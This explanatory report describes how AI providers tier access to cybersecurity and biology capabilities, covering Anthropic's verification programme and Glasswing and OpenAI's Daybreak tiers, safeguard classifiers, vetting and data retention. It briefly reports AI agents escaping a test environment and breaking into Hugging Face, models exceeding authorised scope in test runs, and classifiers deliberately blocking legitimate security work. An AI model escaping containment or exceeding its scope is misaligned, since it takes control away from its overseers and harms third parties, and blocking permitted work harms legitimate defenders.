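# Tiered access to AI capabilities: how providers decide what outside organisations may use

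## How access to a general-purpose model is divided

Under tiered access, the provider of an AI system gives some customers capabilities that it withholds from others. These systems are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a single trained program that can draft a letter, write software or explain a virology paper. The provider is the company that develops the model and controls who may use it. Outside organisations, which may be businesses, public agencies or research groups, use the model but do not control it.

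Providers divide access mostly in cybersecurity and biology, because so many tasks in those fields are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers one model as two products. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable is broadly available with stricter safeguards in both fields, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If a Fable customer asks for an exploit (a program that uses a flaw in software to break into it), a weaker model answers instead. Governments made comparable divisions long before AI providers did, in exports of encryption and satellite images, in nuclear assistance and in foreign aid.

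### What the customer of a hosted model receives

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and large enough computers can run the model. Most customers of the strongest models never receive the weights. They send text over the internet to machines that the provider or a cloud company runs, and they get text back. They do this through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the options on a scale. It starts with models that outsiders cannot access at all, followed by apps, API access, fine-tuning by API, in which customers train the model further for their own needs, and then open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download.

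The step from hosted access to possession of the weights is much larger than the others. A provider that publishes its weights gives third parties unrestricted access and loses the ability to impose rules or fees later, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, retrain the model and run it without logging. Model size limits this somewhat, since ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to support large models, as Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes. With hosted access, every request goes through the provider's machines, so the provider can track activity, limit its rate, refuse requests and close accounts.

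Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave this arm's-length arrangement its name. It also allowed that someone other than the developer might decide on access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the tiers. Different groups can have different kinds of access to the same model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) calls the whole set of permissions an access regime, and gives the example of a company that gives a government safety institute the weights, trusted researchers fine-tuning access and the public a chat window.

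Control over the channel matters because a general-purpose model has no obvious part that a provider could remove to withhold one capability. Its weights contain no labelled block for exploit writing, and fixing a software flaw takes much the same understanding of the code as exploiting it. Beneficial and dangerous work overlap in biology too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic components of snake venom. How far engineers can remove a single skill from trained weights has to be determined by experiment. With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic leaves the shared model intact and restricts what customers can get from it.

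### Five places to draw a line

Item-based control, the oldest kind, restricts a listed good, program or body of technical information. For AI, the natural item to list is the file of weights. A US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it (summarised in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Such a rule does not easily cover hosted access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the weights never leave the country and that "what crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology". The US Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.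 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models seems to contradict them.

A function-based exclusion keeps the model available but withholds help with one kind of task, so the same person can get help with a spreadsheet but not with ransomware. For Fable 5, the model's first version, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. Anthropic intends to block prohibited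 and high-risk requests, and it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a precaution.

Capability tiers sort whole models by strength, using a measurement or threshold, and models above the threshold are treated differently whatever the task. The threshold of 10^26 operations is crude because it counts training computation, which only indirectly indicates what a model can do. Anthropic instead uses a qualitative criterion for its *Covered Models*, a list of models under special rules: a substantial step up in capability from earlier generations, with elevated risk if someone misuses the model. By November 2026 the list held six models, all versions of Fable or Mythos. The rules apply on every platform that offers these models and to every request, whether it is for a birthday poem or about network intrusion.

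Function and tier are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest. One of the tasks that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 is "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. This function is defined partly by a capability threshold, which moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak, or way of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid, would have been serious if it had led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else could find it. Today the same output would score zero for severity, because every scanner detects the flaw.

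The remaining two lines concern people. In end-user vetting, the provider checks who the recipient is before granting access. With an end-use condition, it limits what the recipient may do with what it receives. Use differs from function in that the provider can see the function in the request, whereas the use comes afterwards and often out of its sight. Writing an exploit is a function, while running it against a payroll server is a use, whether the server is one's own or somebody else's. Export law has both kinds of line. Under guidance from the BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, shipments of advanced chips may need a licence if the exporter knows that the AI model they serve is meant for a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence end use or end user.

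A provider can combine these dividing lines, and access to Mythos 5.2 combines most of them. The model is on the list of those above the capability threshold. Customers who want to query it directly for security work must pass vetting under the scheme that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The scheme relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards to one of three degrees and leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. Vetted customers still may not use the model for extortion or the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a narrower product, Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them.

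### The provider's instruments

With trained refusal, the provider teaches the model to decline certain requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so it applies to every customer who uses them. Training can also set finer limits than refusal. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a separate cybersecurity model that the company trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

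A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. Its designers write rules defining the category, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. SC Media reports that in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, a first stage screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working) for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever was flagged. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the boundary too wide, creating a "safety margin" that blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A classifier can also take the customer into account, so that access depends on who is asking as well as what they ask for. Anthropic says it is factoring in "account trust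 signals" for its Opus 5 models.

Fallback makes that margin less disruptive by sending a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Fable go to Claude Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of the company's apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, while API customers must set up the switch themselves. The checks also cover files and search results that the model reads, so a document can trigger a switch even when the typed question is harmless.

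Providers vet applicants by checking their identity. Individuals who apply to the Cyber Verification Program show a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. These checks verify only what the provider designed them to verify. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

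Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its listed models for at least 30 days by default because, it says, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. This conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests. Some hospitals and banks may insist on zero data retention, and Anthropic has made temporary exceptions for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a compromise in which the records are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls.

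Contract terms cover conduct that the provider cannot observe. A member of the verification programme that serves clients through a product or service without approval breaks the terms, and Anthropic can remove that member. The threat of removal deters a firm that depends on its access much more than it deters someone who has just opened an account under a false name.

### One request from three senders

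Suppose three customers send the same file from an open-source appointment-booking program, with the same request, "find the flaw in this code and repair it". A hospital runs the program and wants to fix the flaw. A testing firm has been hired by a second hospital to attack its systems and report any weaknesses. A criminal wants to break into either hospital's systems and demand a ransom.

Restricting access to the model's weights does not distinguish between the three users, since none of them receives the weights and all of them receive text. The restriction still forces the criminal to go through the provider's safeguards, but this is useful only if no open-weight model is good enough to find the flaw.

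The function line also treats the three senders alike, because it operates on the request and their requests are identical. Under Anthropic's categories, repairing a simple or already known flaw is benign, finding one that other tools could find is low-risk, and finding one that only the strongest model could find is something to block. The outcome therefore depends on how well hidden the flaw is, which may be unknown until the model has looked. (Classifiers can also act on the answer, so a late block is possible.) Allowing only the repair doesn't solve the problem because, as Anthropic acknowledges, an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch. The senders' requests begin to differ with the next message. The hospital installs the patch and asks for nothing more. The criminal asks for a working exploit, and so does the testing firm, which needs it to prove to its client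 that the flaw is serious. The classifier blocks both, so the function line separates the hospital from the other two but doesn't separate the testing firm from the criminal. Anthropic says legitimate work in this group is distinguished by who does it and under what authorisation, which the code doesn't show.

Capability tiers change how difficult a flaw all three can find with the model. If the provider withholds its strongest model from everybody, the criminal can't use it to find flaws to exploit, but the hospital can't use it to find and repair them either.

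Vetting can separate the criminal from the other two. The hospital has a registration number, and the firm can show a testing accreditation or public credit for flaws it has found. A criminal has neither, though he might set up a front company or steal the hospital's login. Anthropic guards against stolen credentials by requiring approved organisations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. But customers need no special approval to review code or patch known flaws with the generally available models, so a criminal whose target has an easy flaw may never have to go through vetting.

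Vetting would admit both the hospital and the testing firm, but a condition on use treats them differently. The hospital is working on its own systems, which the programme's ordinary approval covers. The firm is working for a client and needs a further approval for each service it offers. Under the managed-service option, the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Both organisations have told the provider what they are doing and can lose their access if it turns out to be untrue. The criminal claims to be doing the same work as the hospital. Anthropic forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but he has no reason to state his. The provider might still detect him from retained records, for instance if one account submits the booking software of a dozen unrelated hospitals within a week, but by then the model has probably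 answered several of his requests.

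## Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's current rules for cybersecurity customers grew out of two schemes that it ran side by side for about six months in 2026. Under Project Glasswing, it gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations it had chosen. Security professionals could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, but that programme relaxed safeguards only on weaker models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three access tiers.

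### From chosen partners to applicants

Glasswing began on 7 April with about 50 organisations. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among the participants, along with the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The participants could use Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not released, only for defensive work. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

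Anthropic has explained its choice of partners only in general terms. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had covered poorly, and many maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access, and Anthropic consulted the US government, among others, about the expansion.

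Outsiders cannot easily check those estimates because Anthropic declined to name the new participants, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. However, Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations* repeats a Financial Times report that NATO, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, Samsung and the login company Okta were among those with access. The US National Security Agency also got access through Glasswing, according to a US official cited by GovCon Wire.

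Partners in a closed group like this learn about flaws that also threaten people outside it. Anthropic at first restricted what partners could pass on, but it dropped that position on 18 May. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that users could now warn others exposed to similar flaws. Quartz (2026) linked the change to pressure from lawmakers and others who thought the restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made a broader complaint, arguing that selective access had made AI companies a new centre of power in the security industry because they now help decide which defenders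 get the best tools.

The original verification programme was easier to enter. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security researcher, applied on 26 September. He writes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that he showed an official photo ID, filled in a form about his work and listed evidence that anyone could check, including his blog. Anthropic told another applicant in an e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug-bounty work, in which researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws, would no longer be blocked by default.

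Anthropic took an intermediate step in August, when it let business customers run Mythos 5 scans inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic now applies the same idea to how customers of the programme may resell what they get.

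By then Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, far more than it could select one by one. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. However, the count comes from only 33 survey reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. A more important limit is that flaws remain dangerous until they are fixed, and Anthropic considers verification, disclosure and patching the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced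 free scans for open-source projects and a separate programme that sends models and engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

### The three tiers

The table gives the rules as they stood on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, checking and ranking of flaws | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
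| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testing team does mainly offensive work | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, seven-day keys, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
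| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

An API key is a password that a customer's software uses to reach the model, and anyone who copies it can pose as the customer. From 15 December, Defense Access users must also give up long-lived keys and adopt phishing-resistant authentication. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, which replaces the stored key with short-lived credentials.

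Applicants must provide much more evidence after the first tier. For Defense Access, an applicant passes an identity or business check, describes the security work and accepts the terms. The October announcement mentioned individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), but the December instructions do not list proof of such a record among the documents.

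A company's own red team must provide much more evidence. It must document the company's security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug-bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and show its members' competence through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Government red teams must provide the same evidence, except for proof of a security programme. Outside testing firms can qualify with a single credential in the firm's name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.

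Applicants for Specialized Access must prove they are authorised to test critical systems and specify which of their tasks Red Team Access would not allow. Anthropic reviews each applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its programme page gives no criteria for this joint review and does not state whether the government can veto an applicant. In October Anthropic added that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Foreign applicants may well worry about this arrangement, because a US order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone.

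Members of Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic had chosen them because a successful attack on their software would harm so many people. New applicants have to show that they are authorised to attack critical systems, and operating critical infrastructure is no longer enough. A water company that joined Glasswing in June therefore keeps the highest tier, while a similar company applying in December would probably get Defense Access.

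### What stays blocked, and what Anthropic records

Whatever their tier, members may not use the models for extortion, to interfere in elections, to cause physical damage or to destroy data or devices on a large scale. Anthropic also forbids denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that its users cannot reach it, and any request with stated malicious intent. Red Team users also face real-time blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

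Anthropic tested the settings for each tier with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times per setting. With the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the Defense Access settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, or 68 per cent, practically the same as the 67.6 per cent it achieves with no safeguards.

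On this benchmark, the classifiers provide most of the restraint on Defense Access users but none on Red Team users. For Red Team members, Anthropic relies on vetting them properly and detecting abuse afterwards. Because the benchmark consists of attacks, it does not measure how often the Defense settings interrupt legitimate malware analysis. Anthropic warns members in all tiers that the safeguards may still block work they are allowed to do.

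Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations may use every model in the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. The earlier practice was stricter; Van de Meer reported in September that the programme excluded organisations with zero data retention, and Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* told such customers to create a separate workspace with retention switched on. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, only organisations with an exemption can use the programme, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme requires by default.

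If an intruder takes over an exempt customer's account, the exemption leaves Anthropic with much less to examine. Anthropic planned to remedy this with the customer-controlled storage in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was still not generally available in December.

### Passing the capability on to customers

Approval for any tier covers an organisation's work on its own systems and bug-bounty research it does independently. Work for customers requires separate approval, for which Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements by who prompts the model and who sees its output.

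In a managed service, only the member's staff prompt the model and see its raw output. The application describes how the service runs, and a company officer signs off on it. In a constrained product, customers use something built on the model but cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. An unconstrained product is any other customer product, such as a chat window where customers can type what they like.

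In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By December it was also accepting constrained products if they stayed within Defense Access and kept data retention on. Unconstrained products were still unavailable. Cymulate, which sells security testing, is an example of the restriction. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that customers get no direct access to Anthropic's research environment and receive the benefits through Cymulate's own platform.

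Constraining the product offers some protection, because a customer who can only receive patches cannot ask for an exploit. But a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, and a customer who chooses which code the product examines might submit somebody else's. The vendor therefore has to do some of the gatekeeping. Anthropic asks vendors who uses the product and how, and says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended scope.

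Customers of coding tools and similar platforms that run on Claude have another route. If the platform supports the programme, a customer can request an enrolment link and apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access. Anthropic then vets the customer, and the permission applies only to that customer's account on the platform.

### A hospital, a testing firm and a vendor

A regional hospital might want to analyse malware found on one of its computers. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the October announcement, lists regional hospitals among the organisations that qualify for Defense Access. To apply, the hospital's administrator submits the registration details, describes the security team's work and attests to the two security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. On an Enterprise plan, the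 administrator then assigns access to the security team's role. On the cheaper Team plan, access would apply to every user.

Data retention is more likely to cause problems for the hospital, if its privacy rules forbid outside companies to keep logs that might contain patient data. Without an exemption, the hospital would have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or keep such data out of its requests. If it has no red team and wants an outside firm to test its systems by attacking them, Anthropic tells that firm to apply instead.

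Suppose that firm has four employees and lacks the credentials that larger firms can show. To get Red Team Access, it needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the last 12 months. It also needs a Claude Enterprise or API account, background checks and the other controls in the table. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits for Red Team Access.

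The firm still cannot work for the hospital until it registers its testing as a managed service, which Anthropic aims to process in about one week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before registering, the two targets add up to three weeks, and reviews are running late. A firm founded six months ago would fail the registration test however skilled its staff, unless it could obtain a credential such as a CVE credit. A freelance tester who applies as an individual cannot get Red Team Access.

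The third applicant sells security software to mid-sized companies and wants to add an assistant that customers can ask to attack their own test servers. This is an unconstrained product, so Anthropic does not accept the application. The vendor can still join the programme to secure its own code, as long as it keeps customer traffic in a separate workspace without special access. It could redesign the assistant as a scanner that returns a fixed list of patches, which would count as a constrained product. However, constrained products are limited to Defense Access, so it would lose the attack feature. It could also have its own staff run the attacks and deliver reports, if it obtained Red Team Access and approval for a managed service.

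### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Function determines what a member can do with the model. The classifiers permit malware analysis under Defense Access and exploit development only under Red Team Access and higher tiers, while the list of prohibited activities applies to everyone. The choice of tier depends on the user, but function matters here too, because Anthropic considers what work an organisation does and expects offensive work to be central for Red Team applicants.

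Anthropic itself verifies some facts about applicants. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that it checks identities with the help of a verification company, Persona. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't sufficient. After approval, its software enforces certain conditions. A workspace in Anthropic's Console stays inactive until it meets the rules on API keys, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the organisation is back within the limit.

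Other conditions depend on the applicant's word. Organisations attest that they run background checks, control their devices and restrict outbound network traffic. In-house and government red teams also confirm that the right person authorises each test. This last promise matters most because authorisation distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. The list of evidence does not include proof of authorisation for each new target. A redacted report of past work shows that a firm has done legitimate testing, but the model cannot tell from it whether the current target has agreed to be tested. Anthropic can examine the retained requests, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. A dishonest member of the Red Team tier might do serious damage before Anthropic acts.

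In October Anthropic listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including some that an applicant cannot easily change: its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. The caution about such customers seems at odds with the NSA's access through Glasswing, although a contractor that might pass the capability on poses a different risk from an agency that Anthropic deals with directly. The December version of the page omits the list, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies those criteria. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

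Neither version of the page gives figures for applications or refusals, so it is hard to tell how often Anthropic turns away legitimate defenders. The known complaints come from people the classifiers blocked before they had applied. The classifiers blocked Van de Meer in a session that he says had no offensive purpose, and he had hit earlier blocks while tracing a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. He still thinks the barrier is right and would have worried more without it.

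KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) recounts that another developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple flaws in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards halted the work and referred him to the verification programme. KIberblick points out that this is one person's experience and that the developer did not name the model he was using. But in October Anthropic had listed finding flaws in one's own source code among the tasks open to all users, so by its own account he should not have needed special access. The December page lists code review, patches for known problems and the sorting of security alerts, but omits the search for new flaws, which may be a change of policy or merely of wording. The developer did not apply to the programme and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight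 model hosted in the EU.

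## OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began vetting security customers through Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and soon made plans to admit many more. The programme started as a pilot and is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products.

### The February pilot

OpenAI mentioned plans for a trusted access programme in a post on 10 December 2025, which ABP Live summarised in *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats*. In the post, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might help attackers break into large companies. It launched the pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

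OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes baseline safeguards for all users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity. It admitted that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them.

Individuals could reduce the interruptions by proving their identity. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, they submitted a photo of a government ID, and Persona, which Anthropic also uses, processed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that enterprises could request access for a whole team through an OpenAI representative. A higher, invitation-only level was for researchers and teams that needed more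 capable or more permissive models.

OpenAI checked people's identities because, as in the example of the hospital and the criminal, a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. An identity check gives the provider someone to hold responsible, though it doesn't reveal the purpose either. Verified users still had to follow the usual rules, which prohibit stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

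### GPT-5.4-Cyber and its successors

On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams defending critical software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added further tiers and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest ones. The model's first users were vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in the wider programme, mostly large banks and technology companies. The US and British government institutes that test AI models also received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

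GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained further to accept security requests the ordinary version would decline. OpenAI calls it "cyber-permissive". The training also added new kinds of work, especially the analysis of compiled programs. Most commercial software reaches its users as machine instructions, without the source code, so someone who suspects that a program contains malware has to work out what it does from those instructions. Attackers use the same skill to look for flaws in products whose source code they can't see.

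OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. With default access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined when OpenAI asked it to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for attacking the live target and tested it on a local server. OpenAI described this model as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to do better on every security test.

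Many defenders still complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of its flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had first released Sol to a small group of partners at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent after OpenAI removed the external filters for vetted users. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 per cent.

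Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the refusals came from Sol's own training. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, by contrast, the classifiers blocked nearly everything, and without them the model completed about two thirds of the attacks. This helps explain why OpenAI offers its highest tier separate models, while Anthropic can change the settings on a shared one. OpenAI designed its own test, which measures willingness more than skill and leaves out the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends the version without filters.

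GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, but scored lower on an internal test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score partly to the model's shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber also found two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google.

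### Zero data retention and third-party platforms

In April OpenAI warned that customers of its permissive models might face limits on zero data retention. Zero data retention hides misuse that can be seen only across many requests, which matters more with a permissive model because the model refuses less.

When a customer reaches the model through a third-party platform, OpenAI may not know who wrote the request, where the resulting code will run or what it is for. Vetting the platform's operator doesn't reveal whether one of its users is a criminal.

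OpenAI now accommodates both. Approval for the programme still doesn't include zero data retention, but customers can arrange it separately. According to OpenAI's help page, projects with zero data retention must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest security model. Vetted customers can also use the GPT-5.6 models through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic still admits only organisations with a retention exemption.

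### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. It includes tools that scan code and prepare patches, as well as access to the models. In August OpenAI reorganised that access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It now calls Trusted Access for Cyber "Daybreak Access", though its help pages still use both names. The table shows the current rules for its main models.

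| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Secure programming, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, ranking of flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
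| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue covers fewer of the newer models than Red does. A Blue member can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but needs Red to get them on GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI therefore bases access on the model's capability as well as on the customer, even among its general-purpose models.

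After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in the Codex programming app each user must also switch it on. Individuals need a paid plan, and they also need a physical security key so that a stolen password isn't enough to take over a vetted account. In August OpenAI presented both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception.

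GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the strictest conditions. By default, API requests must come from networks approved in advance. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation.

Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its authorised scope in 0.07 per cent of graded test runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of a July breach in which OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Training a model to stay within scope reduces the risk that it exceeds an honest customer's instructions, but offers much less protection against a customer who lies about being authorised to test a system.

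### Wide access or a small first group

OpenAI bases its argument for wide access on what attackers can already do. Existing models help to find flaws, and users can get more from them with more computing time, so OpenAI thinks safeguards and defences can't wait for some future threshold. In February it predicted that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones that no vetting scheme covers. If so, withholding a model from a small hospital leaves the hospital less protected while its attackers use other models.

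OpenAI also considers it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria, such as a strong identity check, which it can apply automatically to thousands of applicants. A small organisation can then qualify without being famous or knowing anyone at OpenAI.

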